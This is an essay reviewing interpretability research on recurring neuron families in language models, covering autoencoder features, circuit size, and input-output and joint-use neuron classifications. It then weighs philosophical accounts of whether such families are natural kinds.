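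The results for "a" depend heavily on width. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated the feature closest to "begins with a".

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, the general feature had mostly split up. Separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" each responded to 78% to 89% of the words beginning with its letters. At the largest width, the general feature returned alongside specific features for each pair of letters. Peng and colleagues think the middle-sized autoencoder saves space by storing "begins with a" and "begins with ab" as one blended direction. The splitting also disappeared when they let the narrower autoencoders use 128 features per input, as the widest did.

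The distinction between first letters also appears in a different unit and a different type of model, which gives the alphabet family some support. But whether "a" has one member or several depends on settings the analyst chooses, whereas the number of alphabet neurons in GPT-2 was fixed by training. The search also started from the letters, so it can't show that someone who hadn't thought of the alphabet would have sorted the features this way.

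### Features in two different models

Peng and colleagues also compared the Gemini model with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, another embedding model, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features for each. They correlated the features' activations on about 89 million texts, because the two models' vectors have different lengths and their directions could not be compared. They found about 11,000 matches (8% of the features) at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. These counts may be slightly low, because they checked only a shortlist of candidates for each feature.

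The matched features include ones for trade tariffs, comments in source code and species of milkvetch, so separately built models can share features for quite narrow topics. But these models differ in much more than their seed, so the figures don't show how many features two runs of the same model would share. The comparison also can't cover the families of prediction, suppression and entropy neurons. An embedding model has no equivalent of these because it outputs a vector representing the text, not a prediction of the next token.

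### Neurons as the parts of a circuit

Autoencoders became popular partly because researchers believed neurons were too mixed to serve as parts of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly.

They tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". A circuit here is a set of units, and its faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains when only those units work normally:

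$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every candidate unit outside the circuit fixed at its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate unit fixed. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 3.8 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, repeats the calculation after fixing only the circuit's own units. It should be close to zero, since a higher score means other units can do the same job.

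Earlier work compared autoencoder features with the individual entries of a feed-forward layer's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. Unlike neurons, those entries are not a privileged basis, so features need not align with them. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the standard method of estimating each unit's importance, which averages gradients over a series of intermediate activations and can be noisy. Their method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values and needs only one gradient calculation.

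With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons did as well as features from autoencoders trained on the same feed-forward layers. The whole model has more than 450,000 neurons. A neuron used at two positions in a sentence counts twice toward the 200, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

This weakens the objection that neuron families describe the wrong unit, but doesn't remove it. The test sentences follow four simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each, and subject–verb agreement is common and exact. A small circuit also doesn't imply that each of its neurons has one meaning, because a neuron that helps choose "have" may do something unrelated in other text. The experiment used one trained model, so it can't show whether another run would use neurons of the same kind.

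### Sorting neurons by what they read and write

The families described so far are defined by either a neuron's input or its output. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze sort neurons by how the two relate. An enrichment neuron's output weights point in the same direction as its input weights, so it adds more of what it detects. A depletion neuron's output weights point in the opposite direction, so it removes what it detects.

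The 12 models use gated layers such as SwiGLU, so each neuron has two sets of input weights, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, which gives six classes. Two sets of weights count as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 and as opposed if below −0.5.

| Output weights compared with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ | Aligned with or opposed to $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ | Neither |
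|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the similarity with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ doesn't matter, because $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ can reverse together.

In all 12 models, conditional enrichment is the most common form of input–output alignment in the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. The 12 models come from six model families, so these neuron families recur across different designs and training texts.

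But the pattern doesn't extend to GPT-2, where most neurons with opposed input and output weights are in the earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that models with gated layers have a different internal structure from older ones. The older models differ in other ways too, so the gate may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, even perfect agreement across five seeds of GPT-2 on where depletion neurons are might not predict where they are in Llama.

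The boundaries between the classes are also partly arbitrary. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below zero similarity, rather than forming their own cluster around zero as a separate type should, and the cut-off of 0.5 runs through these clusters. Gerstner and Schütze also found that conditional neurons often behave like the unconditional ones. A neuron's gate and input weights can be at right angles and still both detect the same concept, so the two can work as a double check. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), and requiring a positive component along both narrows the neuron's response from half of the plane to a quarter.

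### How the two schemes overlap

Gerstner and Schütze compared their classes with Gurnee and colleagues' output-based families for all 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B. Of these, 349,521 (99.2%) belonged to none of the earlier families. In the table, each row combines related subclasses. Prediction and suppression neurons share a column because it isn't possible to distinguish them reliably from a gated model's weights.

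| | Prediction or suppression | Partition | Entropy | Attention deactivation | None of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion, conditional or not | 275 | 149 | 2 | 2 | 12,902 | 13,330 |
| Enrichment, conditional or not | 83 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 122,344 | 122,607 |
| Proportional change | 342 | 155 | 0 | 2 | 23,443 | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | 1,029 | 516 | 0 | 0 | 190,832 | 192,377 |
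| Total | 1,729 | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 349,521 | 352,256 |

The 99.2% figure is weaker evidence about the families than it seems, because it depends on how Gerstner and Schütze defined the groups. They fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000, then set the kurtosis cut-off for prediction and suppression neurons high enough that the groups would not overlap. This gave an excess kurtosis cut-off of about 231, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis of 10 in some of their work. A lower cut-off would have classified more neurons. The comparison also left out every family defined by activating text, so some of the 349,521 unclassified neurons could be unigram or syntax neurons.

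Prediction and suppression neurons appear in every row, so sorting by input and output together would split the family across classes. Yet the two schemes aren't independent. About 2.1% of depletion neurons are prediction or suppression neurons, roughly 30 times the share among enrichment neurons (0.07%). Depth could explain much of this difference, because prediction, suppression and depletion neurons are all most common in late layers. Repeating the comparison within each layer would show whether any link remains.

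Two neurons can both fit the output-based description of a prediction neuron, because each promotes one word, and still affect the model's existing prediction differently. Neuron 28.4737 in OLMo-7B reinforces an existing prediction by raising the probability of "review" when the residual stream already points towards that word. Neuron 29.10900 introduces a new prediction. It raises the probability of "these" when the stream points towards "nowadays" or "today" and away from "these", probably to complete "these days". Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples for being easy to interpret, so these two can't show how often such differences occur.

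### Sorting neurons by joint use

Both schemes above classify neurons one at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by whether the model uses them together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate how much each neuron affects the model's top prediction, and keep the five most important neurons in each layer.
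2. Link two neurons if they appear together on more prompts than their separate frequencies would suggest.
3. Divide the resulting network into tightly linked groups, which the researchers call communities.
4. Test each community on new prompts by removing its neurons, and then by keeping them while removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers.

The importance score in the first step is

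$$\left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's top prediction. It approximates how much the log probability would change if the neuron were silent.

A community explains part of a prediction if removing it changes the output substantially and keeping it nearly preserves the output. Removing every neuron in the tested layers except a few that are always important must also change the output, or the test would be trivial. On 10.3% of the new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer. In a smaller version of the experiment, the figure was 9.9%, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities in the same layer. The communities therefore do much better than chance, but most predictions have no such explanation.

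One community contains six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". (The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large instead predicts the article itself.) On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing all the neurons in the same layers except these six and four constantly important ones, about 86,000 in total, changed the predictions by only 0.053.

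Shilov and colleagues then removed every possible combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts. Removing any one made almost no difference, even though one neuron could perform most of the group's function alone, while removing several could do substantial damage. Testing the ensemble hypothesis for prediction neurons requires this kind of experiment, and here the neurons partly substitute for one another. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

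### Do the communities resemble known families?

Shilov and colleagues described the communities by giving a language model up to 100 prompts for each one, with the predictions before and after removal. The language model assigned labels from a list the researchers had written. The last column below gives the closest neuron family, where there is one.

| Class | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts | Closest neuron family |
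|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Prediction, in part |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Suppression |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | None |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Topic |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | None |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | None |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Syntax |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | None |

The suppression communities have the closest resemblance to their neuron family. They are concentrated in the latest layers studied, as suppression neurons are in GPT-2. In one example, removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%, as expected if suppression neurons lower the probability of a word that would otherwise be too likely. Shilov and colleagues don't report whether these neurons' output weights lower the logit of "fractions", so the match is in behaviour but not yet in mechanism.

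The resemblance is looser for the other classes. A topic neuron is active on text about a subject, whereas a topic community promotes words from that subject. A grammar community can include neurons from a dozen layers that would belong to different families if an analyst sorted them separately. Position, previous-token, alphabet and entropy neurons have no class of their own. Some of these are hard to find with this method because it leaves out the last two layers, where entropy neurons would be most likely to appear. It also considers only the final token of each prompt, so a neuron that marks an earlier token for later use can't appear in a community.

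The language model also assigned the labels after the grouping, from a fixed list, and its instructions included roughly how common some labels had been in an earlier review by hand. The shares in the table therefore depend partly on that list. The communities also do not form a single classification, because the same neuron can fall into different groups when the setting for group size changes. The best single setting explained 5.7% of prompts, and reaching 10.3% required six settings.

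An analyst could compare the schemes without using labels by counting how many neurons in each real and shuffled community are suppression neurons according to their output weights. If joint use and output weights identify the same kind of neuron, the real communities should be much less mixed than the shuffled ones.

### Whether a label predicts behaviour

Calling a neuron a medical-topic neuron implies that it will respond to medical text the analyst hasn't tried. Labels often fail this kind of test. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that found two kinds of error in neuron explanations written by a language model. Observational errors are mistakes about which text activates the neuron, and causal errors are mistakes about how the neuron affects the model.

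Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested how far labels hold when the wording, language or script changes. The labels described autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B, so the results apply only indirectly to neurons. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without loss. A label such as "Olympic athletes" should fit both versions of a sentence equally well.

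Karne selected features for 300 sentences. Each feature was active on both the English original and a reworded Russian translation, and its label described the sentence's content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
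| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian, averaged over its two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English. Part of this gap arises because the features were selected for responding to the English and Russian versions of the sentence, so Karne treats it as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and its miss rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of a language that were most common in the training text.

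The wording of the labels had little effect on the result. The ratio was nearly the same with labels from a second language model, and in an analysis that skipped the check on whether labels described content. So the labels may accurately describe the examples they were based on without indicating where the feature stops responding. The test also counts only misses, so a feature that was active on every sentence would score perfectly. A full test of a label must therefore include text on which the feature should be inactive, as the variance scores for GPT-2's neurons do.

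Some neuron families are more exposed to this problem than others. A unigram neuron's label names a token, so it implies nothing about how the neuron responds to a translation. A prediction neuron's label describes its logit effect, which is the same for every text. Topic and syntax labels imply much more about how a neuron will respond to new text. An analyst could test GPT-2's medical-topic neuron on patients' posts in a health forum, which share the subject of medical abstracts but not the style, and on physics abstracts, which share the style but not the subject. If the neuron responded only to the physics abstracts, "medical" would be the wrong name for it, even if its activations closely matched those of a neuron in every other run.

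## Whether recurrence makes a family a natural kind

A neuron can recur in every training run and still be mislabeled. Even if every label is right, the families may be just convenient groupings. A library's shelf of oversized books, for example, contains only oversized books, but a reader can infer nothing except size from a book's place there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts natural kinds with groupings that reflect human interests and actions. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural, and recurrence across seeds matters more under some accounts than others.

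### What makes a category real

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) tied kinds to induction, which is drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Nelson Goodman pointed out that these emeralds are also "grue", a word he invented for things that are green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before it. The evidence fits both descriptions, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Quine answered that green things form a kind and grue things don't, so only "green" supports predictions about new cases.

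Quine thought that people are born with a sense of which things are similar. *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he adds that science gradually moves from this sense to standards of similarity based on theory. Grouping neurons into families relies on both. Anyone who can read can see that alphabet neurons are alike, but researchers needed a hypothesis about layer normalisation to see what entropy neurons had in common.

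Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that some categories support induction because their members share a cluster of properties, and one or more mechanisms cause those properties to occur together. His main example is a biological species, whose members have similar bodies and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to keep them similar. No property has to be present in every member, and a population halfway to becoming a new species may not clearly belong to either the old species or the new one. Boyd argues that a sharper definition would hide how evolution works.

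He also thinks natural kinds can include things that depend on people. His test is whether the definition has to follow the causal structure of the world. People can define "fish fork" almost as they like, but they can't do the same with "gene" if they want to explain heredity. So a language model's neurons could form natural kinds even though people made the model.

Carl Craver objects in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention enters again when people decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. His *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* examines a case of this. Memory for facts and memory for skills can each fail without the other, which suggests that they depend on different mechanisms. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that they are two kinds of memory, but this follows only if we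 also assume that a natural kind can have no more than one underlying mechanism.

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the requirement for a mechanism and asks only for a stable cluster of properties. Someone might prefer this because a physicist can rely on all electrons having the same mass and charge without knowing of any mechanism that keeps the two together. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that Boyd's clusters explain how some natural kinds exist but don't define what a natural kind is.

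John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, holds that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things. Botanists long placed onions in the lily family because of the plants' structure, while cooks have equally good reasons to separate the two. Both groupings reflect real similarities, and neither has to replace the other.

William Wimsatt's test is whether independent methods detect the same thing. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen ways to calculate the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. They relied on very different phenomena, such as the jiggling of particles in water and the blue of the sky. An error in one would not have affected the others, so their rough agreement was strong evidence that molecules exist.

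| Account | What would make a neuron family real |
|---|---|
| Quine | What analysts learn about some members also holds for members they haven't examined |
| Boyd | Something in the training or architecture causes the members' properties to occur together |
| Craver | As for Boyd, but analysts must also defend their choice of mechanism |
| Slater | The properties stay together when the seed, text or design changes |
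| Dupré | The family supports useful predictions, even if other groupings do too |
| Wimsatt | Methods that don't share the same sources of error find the same family |

### The argument from recurrence

An advocate of the families could argue as follows:

1. Neurons of the same families appear in models trained from different seeds.
2. Analysts did not cause this, because each model had finished training before anyone sorted its neurons.
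3. The best explanation is that the families follow real divisions in how the models compute.
4. The families are therefore probably natural kinds.

The second premise is true of the neurons but not of the families. Training produces the neurons, but analysts decide which ones to count as the same. For several families, the analysts also chose from neurons they already knew recurred across seeds.

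Even-numbered neurons, to take a trivial example, form a family that recurs perfectly, because every layer of every GPT-2 medium model has exactly 2,048 of them. But the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so knowing that a neuron is even-numbered doesn't help to predict anything else about it. Recurrence can therefore support the third premise only if the family also passes a test like Quine's.

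### Recurring neurons don't fix their own boundaries

Suppose ten neurons each have a close match in every run. An analyst can divide them into groups in 115,975 ways, and every grouping recurs because all ten neurons do. One could put the neurons for "a" to "i" in a family with a neuron that suppresses years, and this family, analogous to "grue", would appear in every run as reliably as the alphabet family.

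An advocate can reply that some regularities apply to groups rather than to single neurons. For example, token detectors in the OPT models usually lower the score of the token they detect, so anyone who finds a new detector can predict that its output weights probably do the same. The mixed family of letter and year neurons supports no such predictions beyond those available from treating its two parts separately.

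Description length gives another way to choose between groupings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) links understanding to compression, because a good explanation uses regularities to describe the evidence more briefly. Describing 18 alphabet neurons separately, at 20 words each, takes 360 words. A single 30-word description with a blank for the letter, followed by a list of the 18 letters, takes 48. A family of nine alphabet neurons and nine year neurons needs two descriptions, so grouping them together saves nothing over treating them as two families.

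This criterion also depends on human choices. The short description works only for a reader who already knows the alphabet, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that brevity alone isn't enough, since a compressed file doesn't help anyone understand its contents. Still, both replies rely on what the members of a family share, and the argument from recurrence has no premise about that.

### Seeds as witnesses

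The five GPT-2 medium models share their training text, tokeniser, architecture and optimiser. Wimsatt warned about agreement between models that have so much in common. In one of his examples, several mathematical models in evolutionary biology all made selection between groups look weak. They seemed to confirm one another until Michael Wade showed that they shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this result.

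A calculation with made-up probabilities shows what more seeds can and can't establish. Suppose a family appears in all five GPT-2 runs and has three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Chance that one GPT-2 run has the family | Chance that all five do | Chance that a model with different text and design does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of the seed | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |
| Product of GPT-2's text and design | 95% | 77% | 20% |
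| General feature of language models | 95% | 77% | 90% |

The five runs make an accident about 77,000 times less likely relative to either of the other explanations. But they don't help distinguish a general feature from a product of GPT-2's training text and design, and 500 more such runs wouldn't either. Finding the family in one model with a different design and different training text would favour a general feature by 4.5 to 1, while not finding it there would favour a product of GPT-2's text and design by 8 to 1.

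A follower of Boyd could reply that a kind has to hold only where its mechanisms operate. Interbreeding keeps the members of sexually reproducing species similar. Asexual organisms don't interbreed, but that doesn't make horses any less of a kind. Similarly, entropy neurons should stop working in a model without layer normalisation, as they did when researchers removed it from GPT-2. On this view, the shared architecture doesn't weaken the evidence, because it contains the mechanism that holds the family together.

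The reply works well when researchers can name the mechanism and show what happens without it, but for most families they can't yet do this. If nobody knows why topic neurons form, an analyst can't predict which models should have them, and can explain away any model that lacks them by saying the mechanism wasn't operating there. The reply also allows a kind to cover fewer models. A family that exists only in models with GPT-2's design and training text could be a natural kind, but it would be of little use to someone studying a different model.

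*In Response to Craver* (2016) summarises Craver's objection that people can lump or split the same kind depending on the mechanism they consult. The objection applies here too. Suppose weight decay is the reason that unigram and topic neurons each respond to one thing. The two families should then merge if weight decay defines the kind, but stay separate if the path by which a neuron receives its information defines it, because a unigram neuron needs only the current token while a topic neuron depends on attention to earlier text.

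Boyd speaks of mechanisms in the plural, so his followers can say that weight decay and the path of information both help to define a family. That avoids an arbitrary choice between the two, but it doesn't settle how much difference in either one is enough to split a family. For example, normalisation accounts for much more of entropy neurons' effect in some models than in others. An analyst could count these neurons as stronger and weaker members of one family or as two families with similar effects, depending on how much weight they give to the mechanism.

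On Slater's account, an analyst can report how much the training can change before the family's properties stop occurring together, without identifying the mechanism that keeps them together. A change of seed is one of the smallest changes possible. A family that also survives new training text, a different tokeniser and another nonlinearity is more stable than one that survives only new seeds, whatever the cause. But without knowing the cause, the analyst can't predict which change will break the family.

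### Membership of two families

A neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens may also be active mainly in citations. It belongs with other suppression neurons when neurons are sorted by output, but it might belong with topic neurons when they are sorted by input. If natural kinds had to give each neuron exactly one place, as the periodic table does for atoms, at least one of these families could not be a natural kind.

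Dupré's view allows the neuron to belong to both an output family and an input family, and here the overlap is useful. An analyst can use the output family to predict how removing the neuron will change the probabilities, and the input family to predict in which text the change will occur. An analyst who knew only that the neuron suppresses years couldn't infer that it does so in citations.

Overlapping families must each support predictions of their own to be accepted. Accepting them still weakens the conclusion of the argument from recurrence. An advocate who accepts Dupré's view can claim that the families follow some real divisions in the model's computation, but not that they are the only correct way to divide it. The "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues imagined would become several tables, each for a different purpose.

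### Mechanisms that appear only once

A computation in a neural network could be real even if it appears in only one training run. Oganesson, the element with 118 protons, is as much a chemical element as oxygen, although physicists have made only a handful of its atoms.

The networks trained on group arithmetic come close to this, because some representations appeared in only some seeds. The neurons that implement one of these representations form a group with a clear function, even if no other seed produces it. A rule that accepted only recurring families would exclude that group.

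Recurrence is therefore not necessary for a natural kind, and the even-numbered neurons show that it isn't sufficient either. But each new run supplies unexamined neurons on which an analyst can test predictions from the earlier runs. The argument's first premise could become "in new runs, neurons that fit the family's definition also share properties that the definition doesn't mention". Quine, Boyd and Slater could all accept this kind of evidence, even if they still disagreed about mechanisms and scope. The revised premise would also rule out the even-numbered neurons.

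### Recurrence as the definition of a feature

In the argument from recurrence, recurrence is evidence. It could instead be part of the definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a "feature", the property of the input that a neuron or direction represents.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they seem to appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model. If a feature were instead any function of the input, an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" does. If people had to be able to understand it, the definition would exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, found before any chemist did. Elhage and colleagues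 called their preferred definition slightly circular and said that they weren't overly attached to it.

One way to make it precise is to call a property $f$ a feature if there is some size $N_0$ such that

$$P(\text{a network of size } N \text{ has a neuron for } f) \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } N > N_0$$

where the probability is over training seeds and $\epsilon$ is the failure rate that "reliably" allows. With this definition, an analyst doesn't need to infer from recurrence that a feature is real. A property that passes the test is a feature, and one that never passes it isn't.

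The circularity comes from $N_0$. If nobody can specify it without checking which features have neurons, then "sufficiently large" just means "large enough to have the neuron". No experiment could then show that a property isn't a feature, because its neuron might always appear in a larger network. For example, eight letters have no universal alphabet neuron in the first GPT-2 medium model. They might not be features in this sense, or the model might be too small.

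Some evidence fits the idea behind the definition. The larger models that Dravid and colleagues compared had more matched neurons, as expected if larger networks have neurons dedicated to more features. But matched neurons made up a smaller share of all neurons in the larger models, so there is no sign that mixed neurons are about to disappear from large networks.

The definition deliberately includes features that a small network cannot keep separate. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When several features were often present at once, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranging their directions in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so they overlap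 slightly. No feature has a dimension to itself, but all five would count under the definition because a larger network could keep them separate.

Rotating the whole pentagon doesn't change this network's output, just as rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output of the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied. Networks trained from two different seeds could therefore share all five features without having any matching hidden units.

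Even if researchers accepted the definition, it wouldn't determine which features belong to the same family. It applies to individual features, such as "the letter f", and gives no basis for grouping the features for "f" and "g" together or for separating both from the feature for a common word. It also defines features as properties of the input, so it doesn't directly cover prediction, suppression and entropy neurons, which analysts group by their effect on the output.

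### Human concepts and single units

People chose all the labels for these families, and people tend to find patterns they already know. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that researchers have accepted weak evidence that single units represent human concepts. He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

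Much of Freiesleben's evidence comes from image classifiers. In one common method, software generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, and a person describes what it shows. Freiesleben points out that the result depends heavily on the starting image and the random seed. People also look for familiar objects in these strange pictures, and they would probably not recognise a texture that is useful to the network but not to humans.

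Another method, network dissection, compares the part of an image that activates a unit with the part that a person has marked as showing a concept. Its score is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{total area covered by either region}}$$

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If the two regions each cover 100 pixels and overlap in only 8, the score is 8/192, or 0.042, and the unit passes. The best examples scored no more than 0.30. Only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset matched any unit, but one network had up to 37 units for "airplane".

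When researchers removed units matched to a concept, accuracy on the relevant class fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Other researchers discouraged units from specialising in one class during training, and performance sometimes improved. Freiesleben concludes that neural networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but that they don't store the human ones in single units.

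His criticism is convincing for these image classifiers but applies only partly to GPT-2. The variance scores for GPT-2 neurons test a label on more than the strongest activations. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large also nearly meets both of his conditions, because its activity tracks predictions of " an" and patching it shifts the model's choice of article. His criticism still applies to the many other neurons that have passed only the activation test.

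Freiesleben's condition about removal can also be too strict when several units do the same job. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would only slightly reduce a network's ability to detect airplanes, because removing units has small effects. But these effects may not simply add up. For example, the neurons in the Llama community that chooses the word after "an" could partly substitute for one another. A fair test would therefore remove the airplane units together as well as singly.

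Confirmation bias is also less likely to explain some families than others. Researchers who look for neurons that respond to letters will tend to find them if there are any. Nobody was looking for entropy neurons, and the first one attracted attention because it did not fit researchers' expectations.

### Kinds of text and kinds of neuron

Letters are a human convention, and a different writing system would have given the models different letters, or none. If the alphabet family recurs across seeds, this may show only that the training text contains letters.

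Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve people, with their particular aims and abilities, and also a wide range of other agents. If separate models all develop a neuron for "f", then "f" is useful to learners other than people. But five copies of GPT-2 are not a wide range of learners, because they share the same task, design and training text, and people wrote that text.

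Categories of text that a model uses, such as "the letter f", also differ from categories of neuron that researchers use to study models, such as "alphabet neuron". "The letter f" could be useful to every language model even if "alphabet neuron" were useless to researchers, because the neurons for different letters might have nothing in common beyond their labels. Entropy neurons may instead form a good category for researchers without matching any concept that a reader would use to describe the text.

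### Replies to the sceptic

A network that performs well on new data must have learned regularities from its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the network's internal computations contain an explanation of how it uses those regularities, which researchers can discover. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the activations in the model's layers. An explanation that matches the outputs but gets the steps wrong is therefore unfaithful, however natural it seems to people.

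Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that explanations depend on the people who give them, because researchers start with certain concepts and need different levels of detail for different purposes. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only a rough grouping of its neurons, while someone who wants guarantees about its behaviour needs a more exact one. This fits Dupré's view better than it fits the hope for a single correct list of families. Their account is also compatible with part of Freiesleben's position, because they say that the variables in a model's computation are generally not single neurons.

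They adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the model must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the model mistake one input for another. The third condition goes beyond Freiesleben's two. To test whether a neuron represents the letter "f", an analyst could copy its activation from a text with an "f" into a text with a "g". If it does, the model should become more likely to continue as though it had read "f".

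Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more cautious about what such tests establish. They distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. Matching activations across seeds and scoring labels both give the first, weaker kind of evidence. Ablation and activation patching give the second, but only for the changes and prompts that researchers have tested.

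Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to several explanations that fit equally well, rather than to one. Two ways of sorting neurons into families may fit every experiment so far but imply different results for the next one. They also warn that people may project human concepts onto alien structure, and that researchers may need new words for what they find.

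A magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, but bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. Similarly, the logit effect of the entropy neuron in GPT-2 medium did not reveal its influence on the model's confidence, which became visible only when Gurnee and colleagues varied the neuron's activation.
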